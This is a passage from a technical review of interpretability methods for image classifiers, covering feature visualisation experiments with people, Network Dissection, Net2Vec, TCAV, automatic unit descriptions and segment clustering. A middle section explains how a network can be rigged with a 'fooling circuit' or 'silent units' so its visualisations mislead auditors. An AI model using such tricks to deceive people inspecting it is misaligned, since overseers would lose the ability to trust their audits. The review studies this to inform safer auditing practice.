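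The test used 18 units from nine layers of GoogLeNet. It involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of the five main conditions. Their accuracy was 67 ± 4 per cent with synthetic images as references and 60 ± 3 per cent without references. Accuracy was also 66 to 67 per cent with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others.

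The synthetic images therefore raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Even this may overstate their usefulness, because people can do fairly well by following simple rules. Always choosing the version in which the main object remains visible gives 63 per cent, as does always choosing the one in which the square covers the area with less variation, such as plain sky. Inattentive crowd workers don't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers, who knew exactly how the test worked, scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

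This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that synthetic images give people a better grasp of causes than photographs do. It is weaker evidence about how well anyone could understand these units, because a square of fixed size may not cover the important part well, and in some pairs the two versions produced similar activations. People tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger. Results also varied widely between units. A few were easy, but on most, people scored close to or just above chance.

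### Repeating the task with newer pictures

Both experiments used the Fourier method, which later methods were designed to improve on. Fel and colleagues ran the covering task with 174 people to test MACO, their method with fixed wave magnitudes, on two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet50) and a vision transformer. MACO's pictures led to significantly better predictions than the Fourier pictures, which were not significantly better than no pictures. People found the transformer the hardest of the three to predict. All the units were class outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that MACO helps with units in the middle of a network.

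Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, did include inner units. Their method, VITAL, starts from real image patches that activate the unit. It then adjusts a synthetic image until the activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those from the real patches. For inner units, it gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response, so that grass behind a bird should not appear in a picture of a beak detector. They repeated the covering task with 42 people and 13 units of ResNet50:

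| Method | Correct answers, four class outputs | Correct answers, nine inner units |
|---|---:|---:|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| Fourier | 90.48% | 87.30% |

The Fourier pictures scored 20 points higher here than in the 2021 experiment, but the network and units were different, and a sample of nine inner units could easily be less difficult than most. The published results also include no scores for people who saw no pictures or who saw photographs, so we can't calculate how much any of the three methods helps. VITAL may be the clearest of the three, but it takes its statistics from photographs, so comparing it with the photographs themselves is especially important.

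In a separate study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 people rated pictures and described some of them in their own words. Their descriptions of VITAL's class pictures were closer to the correct class names than their descriptions of the competing pictures. But Görgün and colleagues report that people had low confidence in some pictures of ResNet50's inner units.

### Larger and more accurate networks

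A larger network has more units, so it might have less need to represent several features with one unit, which would make its units easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by repeating the task of choosing between two photographs for units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

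None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder. People scored around 80 per cent for every network when the references were photographs, and lower for every network when they were synthetic images. Among the newer networks, people scored highest with synthetic images for a ResNet-50 given adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in the pixels. Even for that network, photographs helped much more.

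Synthetic images may have scored low for newer networks partly because the Fourier method works poorly on deeper networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its settings for each network, but they note that no method for transformers was generally accepted. Scores for the photographs, which avoid this problem, didn't improve with scale either, so the main conclusion probably doesn't depend on the choice of visualisation method.

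All these scores come from an easy version of the task, in which people chose between the most and least activating photographs in the whole collection. For two ResNet-50 networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by taking the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile of activations and making the other one correspondingly less extreme. Scores fell sharply with photographic references, and almost to chance with synthetic ones.

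The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to different things at these slightly lower activations. The activations form a single smooth distribution, without a separate peak at the top, and Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that the unit behaves the same way throughout the range. I would not put it that strongly, because two concepts can produce overlapping ranges of activation, and their combined distribution would still look smooth.

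### Rigging a network to produce false pictures

In all these experiments, nobody had altered the network to make its pictures misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same picture but behave differently on the relevant test images. They found two ways to alter a network so that its visualisations are false while it still classifies photographs normally.

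The first is a *fooling circuit* of six units. Suppose that unit F in the last layer of GoogLeNet responds to feathers and unit D responds to donuts. The aim is to build a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut. This requires a small extra classifier, E, which looks at the input image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Two intermediate units, B and C, then act as switches. With a large constant k, one can write the circuit as

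B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

If k = 100 and the input is a photograph of a feather, with F = 8, D = 0.5 and E = 1, then B is ReLU(−99.5) = 0 and C is 8, so A is 8, the same as F. During visualisation E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Gradient ascent can then increase A only by making the image more like a donut. The classifier was right for 99.49 per cent of test images. The task is easy because visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph.

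Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, giving each class the picture of another class. They could also make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter for a fixed pattern. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent for the network's top prediction and from 88.858 to 88.330 per cent for its top five. The small loss comes from the classifier's occasional mistakes.

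The other method needs no classifier. It exploits the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In a middle layer of ResNet-50, the researchers added a second term to each unit's normal output y:

ȳ = y + Δy, where Δy = ReLU(Conv(x, Θ̄) + b)

Here x is the layer's input and Conv applies the new filter Θ̄ to it. This filter combines the unit's original filter with a strong component at right angles to it. The bias b is so negative that Δy stays at zero for natural images, so Geirhos and colleagues call the added units *silent*. When gradient ascent pushes the activation beyond the natural range, the silent unit switches on and its filter dominates the picture. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. A method that aims for ordinary levels of activation, as EnergyDPS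 does, might avoid this problem, but Geirhos and colleagues did not test one.

### Whether honest networks process the pictures like photographs

The fooling circuit works because photographs and synthetic images take different paths through it. Geirhos and colleagues then checked whether something similar happens in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They visualised its class outputs, fed the images back into the network, and recorded the activations in each layer. They compared these with the activations from photographs using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank their entries.

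They rescaled the result so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between a class's visualisation and its photographs was roughly 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to a real cat as an aeroplane is. It rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

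Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a good picture might differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour, but they expected agreement in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. The result is a serious concern because nobody had tampered with this network, but it covers only one visualisation method, one network and its class outputs. The check also doesn't directly measure what people learn, since a picture could convey the right concept to a person while producing unusual activations in the intermediate layers.

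### What the theorems prove

Knowing where a function reaches its maximum generally gives very little information about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues prove theorems about activation maximisation based on this observation.

Let f(x) be a unit's response to an image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal visualisation method, which returns the exact images that give the lowest and highest responses, along with those responses, f_min and f_max. A viewer may then use any rule to predict f(x) for other images. One rule is to ignore the pictures and always guess the midpoint of f_min and f_max, which is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2.

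Their first theorem shows that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every unit f and every prediction rule, there is another possible unit f′ with the same two extreme images and responses, for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. In the toy layer, suppose a viewer knows only that channel 2 gives its highest response, 4, to P5 and its lowest, 1, to P2. Its response to the cat face P1 could be anything from 1 to 4. A guess of 2.5 is wrong by at most 1.5, while any other guess could be wrong by more.

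The theorem still holds if the viewer knows that f is a neural network, that it was trained by minimising its error on training data, or that it consists of linear pieces. A second theorem shows that the pictures can't guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A general guarantee requires the viewer to know something very restrictive about f, such as that it is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. The easier question can also be answered if f can change only slowly from one image to the next and the viewer knows the limit.

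These worst-case results cover every possible input, including images that no camera would produce, and the unit f′ for which a given rule fails need not resemble anything that training would create. People in the experiments beat chance, so real units are evidently more predictable on photographs than in the worst case. The theorems also cover only the two extreme images. A viewer who sees nine different pictures knows somewhat more, but if the function is unrestricted, no finite set of examples determines its response to a new image. The same argument applies to photographs used as references, yet these work rather well in practice.

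### How far the criticism reaches

Both kinds of rigging require access to the model. A researcher who trained a network, or downloaded it from a trusted source, has little reason to fear a fooling circuit, and Geirhos and colleagues say the scenario may rarely be plausible. The risk matters more for an outside auditor, because a company that wanted to hide something from a regulator could alter the network before handing it over. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against relying on visualisations in such audits.

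Checking the pictures against photographs would expose the rigging described above, because the photographs that activate unit A most strongly would show feathers rather than a donut. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining visualisations with examples from the dataset, but they cite work by Nanfack and colleagues showing that someone can manipulate those examples too.

They still call feature visualisation a useful tool, and recommend it for exploring a network and forming hypotheses rather than for confirming them. The experiments with people support much the same policy. Synthetic images carry some information about a unit, but it is better to look at photographs first if they are available.

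### A bad picture and a badly chosen unit

A picture can fail because it misrepresents a unit that would otherwise be easy to understand. Unit A in the rigged network is an extreme case, because it detects feathers when shown photographs. Borowski and colleagues' experiment provides a milder one. People predicted the same units' responses with 92 per cent accuracy using photographs and 82 per cent using synthetic images, so the synthetic images left out some information about those units. The remedy is a better visualisation method or a good set of photographs.

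A picture can also be accurate but fail to identify a single concept, because the unit responds to several. GoogLeNet's unit 55, for example, responds to both cats and cars, and a better picture wouldn't change that. Görgün and colleagues give similar examples from ResNet50. For channel 485, MACO's picture mixes a burrito with the body of a dog, while VITAL produces a separate picture of each. Separate pictures make the mixture easier to see, but the channel still responds to both, and a high activation doesn't show which one is in the image. Telling them apart requires looking at other units' activations for the same image. Only this second fault calls for methods that group or decompose whole activation vectors.

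The experiments don't establish how common each fault is. Borowski and colleagues informally observed that difficult units tended to have very varied reference images, or features that matched no human concept. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel assumed that features correspond to single units. They point out that above-chance scores give this assumption some support but don't rule out other arrangements.

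*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests testing this more directly by repeating the MACO experiment with directions found by a discovery method instead of single units. If people could predict responses along those directions better than they could predict unit responses from the same kind of picture, that would be good evidence that units were the wrong things to picture.

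## Matching units and directions to concepts chosen in advance

The people in these experiments had to work out what a unit's pictures had in common. Methods that start from chosen concepts avoid this, because a program checks which of the concepts a unit or direction matches. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) calls this concept detection, as opposed to concept discovery.

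### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated every unit as if its job were to mark out one kind of thing in an image. They merged several labelled image collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit k, the procedure is as follows:

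1. Run the Broden images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's responses exceed, over all images and positions.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labels and mark every pixel above the threshold. This gives a mask Mₖ.
4. Compare the mask with the labelled region L꜀ of every concept c, using the *intersection over union* (IoU) across the whole dataset:

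   IoU = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, name the unit after that concept.

Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so the mask covers about 5,000. Cats cover 20,000 pixels, and 3,000 pixels of the mask lie on cats. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.136, so the unit gets the name "cat". Now suppose that another 1,500 pixels of the mask lie on cars, which also cover 20,000. The IoU for cars is 1,500 / 23,500 = 0.064, also above the cut-off. Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring label, so a unit like GoogLeNet's unit 55 could appear in the results as a cat detector.

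The cut-off is lenient in this example, since an overlap of 962 pixels would be enough and four fifths of the mask could lie outside cats. But it is strict for very common concepts. If a concept covers 200,000 pixels, a mask of 5,000 pixels that lies entirely inside it scores only 0.025 and fails. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the score is probably safer for comparing networks than for deciding what a particular unit means.

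They also checked the names with human raters, using an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. For 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, conv5, raters agreed with a description that other people had written. Among those units, raters accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's names and 91 per cent of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that, in conv5, the raters accepted 75 per cent of the names for object units but only 39 per cent for texture units.

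In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-labelled regions with the output of a segmentation model that recognises 1,825 concepts, and set the mask to cover the top 1 per cent of responses. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the 512 units matched 93 different concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 detects aeroplanes, with an IoU of 0.09, although the network's training labels included "airfield" and "runway" but not "airplane". A threshold on this unit separated aeroplanes from the other classes in ImageNet with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

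To see whether the network uses such units, the researchers forced some of them to output zero. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy over all scene classes hardly changed. This is good evidence that units with sensible names contribute to the network's classifications. But the researchers chose the units for their effect and looked up the names afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that a unit's name describes everything it contributes.

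### Rotating the basis

Any direction in activation space might match some concept on a list of 1,197, and then the units would not be special. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by replacing the activation vector f(x), the 256 responses of AlexNet's conv5, with 256 random combinations of those responses, r = Qf(x), where Q is a random rotation. As with the residual stream, such a rotation can leave the network's outputs unchanged.

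The full rotation cut the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations cut it by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network on the rotated activations. The network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, against 51.9 per cent when they retrained it without the rotation. A network can therefore be about as accurate when its units match far fewer concepts.

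The result is consistent with *Feature Visualization*, which reports that random directions are interpretable less often than units. But the result applies only to random directions, and a random rotation of a 256-dimensional space is very unlikely to include the few directions that might match a concept better than any unit does.

### Net2Vec: several filters for one concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, searched for better directions with the help of labels. They begin with a counting argument: a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must be combinations of channels. For each concept they learned one weight wₖ per filter and predicted where the concept appears:

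M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 wherever filter k's response Aₖ exceeds the same 0.5 per cent threshold as before, and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that value is above ½, which happens when the sum is positive. Negative weights can therefore cancel another filter's unwanted responses. Suppose one filter responds to cats and cars and another only to cars. With weights of 1 and −2, the sum is 1 on a cat and −1 on a car, so the combination marks only the cat.

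Fong and Vedaldi did this for 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels, mostly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They compared each learned combination with the best single filter for the same concept, on images they had not used for training. A second task required only detecting whether an image contained the concept. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best filter.

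| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Recognising that it is present | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

Performance at marking pixels improved by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without them. Performance in conv5 peaked with about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. One filter can also serve several concepts. Filter 66 in conv5 seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helps to identify sheep, horses and cows.

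A combination has a built-in advantage over a single filter, which is just a combination with one non-zero weight, but this doesn't guarantee better results on new images. The failures are mostly explained by a shortage of training images, since 103 of the 133 concepts that the combinations recognised less well in conv5 had at most 20. Net2Vec is therefore fairly strong early evidence that information about most concepts is spread over several units. It doesn't test whether the network's later layers combine the filters in the same way, and it can't distinguish superposition from features that merely lie at an angle to the units.

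The two findings are compatible. Single units match concepts much better than random directions do, and fitted directions match them better still. Fong and Vedaldi also found that, from the third layer on, a filter's IoU correlated significantly with its learned weight for around 80 per cent of concepts.

The weights also allow concepts to be compared, because they represent each concept as a vector. In conv5, the nearest neighbours of "dog" are "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). Adding "blue" to "grass" and subtracting "green" gives a vector whose nearest concept is "sky", but the match is weak, with a similarity of only 0.17.

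### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Net2Vec still depends on a large labelled dataset. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by collecting examples of it, in one case 30 pictures from a search engine. Their method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". It estimates how a class score depends on the concept:

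1. Collect images of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. Record the activations fₗ(x) of both sets in layer l.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector of length 1 perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept's side, is the *concept activation vector* v.
3. For every image x of a class k, such as zebras, calculate how the class score h changes for a small step along v:

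   S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(fₗ(x) + εv) − h(fₗ(x))] / ε = ∇h(fₗ(x)) · v

4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images Xₖ for which the class score rises:

   TCAV = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The size of the rise makes no difference, so a tiny rise on every photograph would give a score of 1. If all the layers above l are linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single vector can only score 0 or 1.

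The vector depends on the counterexamples as well as the examples. In the toy layer, the widest-margin boundary between the cat faces P1 and P2 and the car bodies P3 and P4 is perpendicular to (1, 0, −1). Channel 2 has a weight of zero in this vector because cars activate it as much as cats do. Replacing the cars with an empty patch, (0, 0, 0), changes the vector to (1, 1, 0), which is the cat direction.

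A concept can also seem important by chance. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole layer, so every channel has a separate weight at every position. For mixed4e that makes 14 × 14 × 832 = 163,072 weights, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any two small sets of images. They therefore repeat the procedure with many different random sets, typically 500, and use a t-test to check that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" seemed important for zebras until this test ruled it out.

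Many of the results for GoogLeNet and Inception V3 were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others revealed biases, such as a link between "female" and the class "apron". To test the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. Accuracy on images without captions showed how far a network relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely followed this measure for cabs and cucumbers. But 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction, correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time. The test is sensible but small, and its two concepts were unusually easy to tell apart.

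A set of examples often contains more than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the pictures of CEOs showed suits. A high score for "CEO" might therefore reflect clothing. Graziani and colleagues add that the vectors of two unrelated concepts can point in nearly the same direction, in which case a test of one partly tests the other.

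### Automatic descriptions of units

Later methods do not need labelled regions or example sets. In MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022), people first describe the images that most strongly activate a number of units, and a generative model learns from these descriptions to caption other units. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that give an image and a text similar vectors if the text fits the image. The user supplies N unlabelled images and a list of M words. CLIP-Dissect makes an N × M table of how well each word fits each image, records the unit's average response to each image, and picks the word whose column best matches these responses.

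Plain cosine similarity worked badly for the last step, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. A better score for a word t is

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where B is the set of images that activate the unit most. The second term favours rarer words, so that "thing" doesn't win every time. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version lets images belong to B to a degree. Both versions multiply the word's probabilities over the images, so a word has to fit nearly all of them. For a unit that responds to cats and cars, neither "cat" nor "car" does, and a vaguer word may win.

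Oikarinen and Weng scored the methods on output units, whose correct names are known. Using Broden's concept list, CLIP-Dissect named 58 per cent of 267 scene outputs correctly, against 44 per cent for Network Dissection, even though CLIP-Dissect had no pixel labels. But each of these units stands for one class, so the comparison leaves out the units that are hardest to describe. Oikarinen and Weng also judged descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and rated about 65 per cent of them a good match.

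Language models can describe neurons in free text instead of choosing from a word list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace much of this work to Bills and colleagues. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each neuron in the smaller model GPT-2 XL from text that strongly activates it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Low scores are hard to interpret because the description may be poor, the neuron may have no simple meaning, or the predicting model may have failed. According to Feldhus and Kopf, most methods still assign one description to each neuron, which cannot work well for polysemantic neurons.

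Recent work loosens this assumption. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to logical combinations of concepts, such as "cat or car", and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) allows combinations of concepts from outside a fixed vocabulary. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any function that turns the input into a single number. This includes directions and the latents of sparse autoencoders, so the same tools can be used to name the units that a discovery method returns.

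In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Tolias, Sanborn and Karantzas (2026) tested such descriptions on neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They described the neurons in words and generated images from the descriptions. In area V4, images made to activate a neuron pushed 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10 per cent for random images. This is a harder test than asking people whether a phrase fits the top images. But a cell that responded to both cats and cars could pass it with the description "cat", so passing shows that a description is enough to generate images that activate the neuron, but not that it covers everything the neuron responds to.

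### Concepts missing from the list

A method that chooses from a fixed list can't find a concept that isn't on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit which cleanly detects something absent from Broden will score badly, just like a unit with no clear meaning. The result can be more misleading when the list contains a similar concept, because the unit is then given that concept's name. For example, Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

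The list of concepts can also distort conclusions about the network as a whole. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 to 768 units, many more concepts had a matching unit, but widening it further to 2,048 added few. They suggest that AlexNet can't separate any more concepts, or that more would not help it classify scenes. Alternatively, the extra units may respond to things that Broden doesn't include.

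Longer lists of candidate names help up to a point. Oikarinen and Weng measured how close CLIP-Dissect's names for the output units of an ImageNet classifier came to the true class names, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common English words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names themselves, but nobody has such a list for units inside the network. Free-text descriptions don't need a list, but they are still limited to what the describing model can put into words and what the chosen examples show.

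TCAV has the same limit, since it scores only the concepts that a user thinks to test. Kim and colleagues suggested identifying concepts automatically as future work. Ghorbani and colleagues addressed this two years later with ACE, which groups image patches and then uses TCAV to score the groups.

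## Grouping by similarity: clusters of image patches, activations and filters

ACE finds its candidate concepts by *clustering*, which means grouping similar items. Clustering the rows of the activation matrix groups places in the data where the whole layer responds similarly. In ACE, each row describes one image segment, because ACE cuts each image into segments and runs each segment through the network separately. Clustering the columns instead produces groups of filters.

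The usual algorithm is *k-means*. The user chooses a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm starts with K centres. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances between items and their centres. Every item belongs to exactly one cluster.

The toy layer shows two difficulties with this. First, patches with large numbers can dominate the result. With K = 2, the best solution on the raw numbers puts P5 (the cat on a car) in a cluster by itself and all the other patches together, with a sum of 6.5. Separating cats from cars gives 9, whichever side P5 joins, because P5 has much larger numbers than the rest. Dividing every row by its length removes this effect, and k-means then separates the cats from the cars. Second, P5 fits equally well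 in either group, with a cosine similarity of 0.866 to both, so a hard cluster must drop one of its two concepts. With K = 3, P5 gets its own cluster again. "Cat on a car" describes that cluster correctly, but the result doesn't show that it combines the other two.

### Object parts from activation vectors

Four years before ACE, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, proposed that networks represent parts of objects by combinations of filters rather than by single filters. They ran photographs of six kinds of vehicle through a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. For each kind, they cropped the photographs to the vehicles, sampled activation vectors at random positions, scaled each vector to length 1 and clustered the vectors with a version of k-means. They started with as many clusters as the layer had filters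 (512 in the layer they mainly used), then merged similar ones. This left between 176 clusters (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes).

The patches in a cluster mostly looked alike. By a rough estimate, 70 per cent of the clusters were visually consistent, compared with 30 per cent of the filters. Wang and colleagues also turned each cluster into a detector, which marks a part wherever the activation vector is close enough to the cluster's centre. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is 1 if a detector ranks every true instance above every false alarm. Across seven labelled points on cars, such as wheels and headlights, the best cluster for each point averaged 0.45, the best filter 0.38, and a classifier trained on the labels 0.58. The clusters scored higher than the filters even though there were fewer to choose from, 176 compared with 512.

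Scaling the vectors to length 1 was critical, as in the toy layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that an activation vector's direction, not its length, carries the visual information. The number of clusters mattered less. Without merging, 64 clusters scored 0.40 for cars and 512 scored 0.48.

However, clusters and parts did not match one to one. Some clusters detected two to four parts that look similar, such as the side and front windows of a car. Others detected background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, and a few had no obvious meaning. Often, several clusters covered different areas of the same part, and many clusters responded to a part only from a particular viewpoint.

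This work partly anticipated what the field still lacked in 2017. It required no labels for parts, but it did require each vehicle's class and position in the photograph. The researchers tested one architecture and judged for themselves whether the patches looked alike.

### ACE step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3, an image classifier, for 100 ImageNet classes. For each class, the procedure is as follows:

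1. Take 50 images of the class and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Large segments tend to contain objects or parts, and small ones textures or colours.
2. Surround each segment with grey, resize it to the network's input size and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Cluster these activations by k-means with K = 25.
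4. Keep only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre.
5. Drop clusters that are rare in the class. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the images. One found in fewer images stays only if it has many segments.
6. Score each remaining cluster's importance for the class with TCAV, using the segments as the concept's examples.

The rarity rule removes clusters such as one made up of grass from a single photograph of a police van. When grass fills the photograph, its many segments look alike and cluster together, although grass has little to do with police vans.

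Three segmentations give 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class, of which step 4 keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000. About six in seven segments therefore never appear in any concept, which must be part of the reason the published examples look so tidy.

The choice of 25 clusters is also arbitrary, so the number of concepts a class appears to have depends largely on the user. Ghorbani and colleagues tried affinity propagation, an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, but it typically returned 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that includes ACE, uses 10 clusters and a different layer by default.

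#### What people made of the clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the coherency of ACE's concepts with an intruder task. Thirty people saw six images at a time and had to find the one that did not belong. They were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts, with 15 questions of each kind. Guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time.

Thirty people also compared four segments from one ACE cluster with four random segments from the same class and picked the more meaningful set. They picked the cluster 95.6 per cent of the time. Then they described it in one word. On average, 56 per cent of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent of the words were among the two most common. In one question, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

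These results are good evidence that people can see what the members of an ACE cluster have in common, but weaker evidence that each cluster represents one definite concept. In the example above, people clearly recognised the content of the images but disagreed about whether the concept was the whole person or the face. The tests also covered few clusters, and only after outliers had been removed.

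#### Whether the clusters matter to the classifier

Some of the important concepts were unsurprising, such as the lettering on police vans. For the basketball class, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images from this class and found a jersey in 48.

They then deleted concepts from 1,000 new images. Without the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still chose the right class more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance among 1,000 classes. The clusters evidently contain much of what the network relies on for those 20 classes. For the rest, either the arrangement of the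 parts matters more or ACE missed something the network relies on.

#### Dependence on the segments

ACE can only find concepts that fill a connected group of pixels, and SLIC sets the boundaries of those groups. Ghorbani and colleagues chose SLIC for its speed and accepted that some segments would be meaningless or contain several things. They mention clusters that made little sense, though none ranked among the five most important for any class. ACE also returned apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. It is unclear whether the network distinguishes these or k-means split one concept into three.

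The grey surround and the resizing in step 2 also produce images unlike anything in the training data, such as a car wheel enlarged to fill the whole input, possibly stretched, and set against flat grey. The wheel's activations may therefore differ from those it produces as part of a car.

### Better segments

Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022), in *SegDiscover*, also cluster segments but change most of the steps. They merge very small or irregular segments with a neighbour of similar colour. They argue that plain k-means works poorly because some concepts spread over a much larger region of activation space than others, so it can split a large concept and join small ones together. They therefore make far more clusters than they need, then group the centres with spectral clustering, which can follow a chain of neighbouring points and so recover groups of uneven size. They apply spectral clustering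 only to the centres because applying it to all the segments would take too much computation. Finally, they train a second network to predict each pixel's cluster from the whole image, which can correct errors such as a piece of pale wall assigned to the "sky" cluster.

*SegDiscover* assigns every pixel to one concept, so its output can be compared with human labels. After matching each cluster to a label, it reached an average intersection over union of 14.2 per cent on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, and 10.3 per cent on street scenes from Cityscapes. The best competing method scored 12.5 and 10.2 per cent. Most of the clusters therefore overlap only loosely with the labelled categories. A cluster with low overlap might still correspond to something nobody labelled, but someone would have to check.

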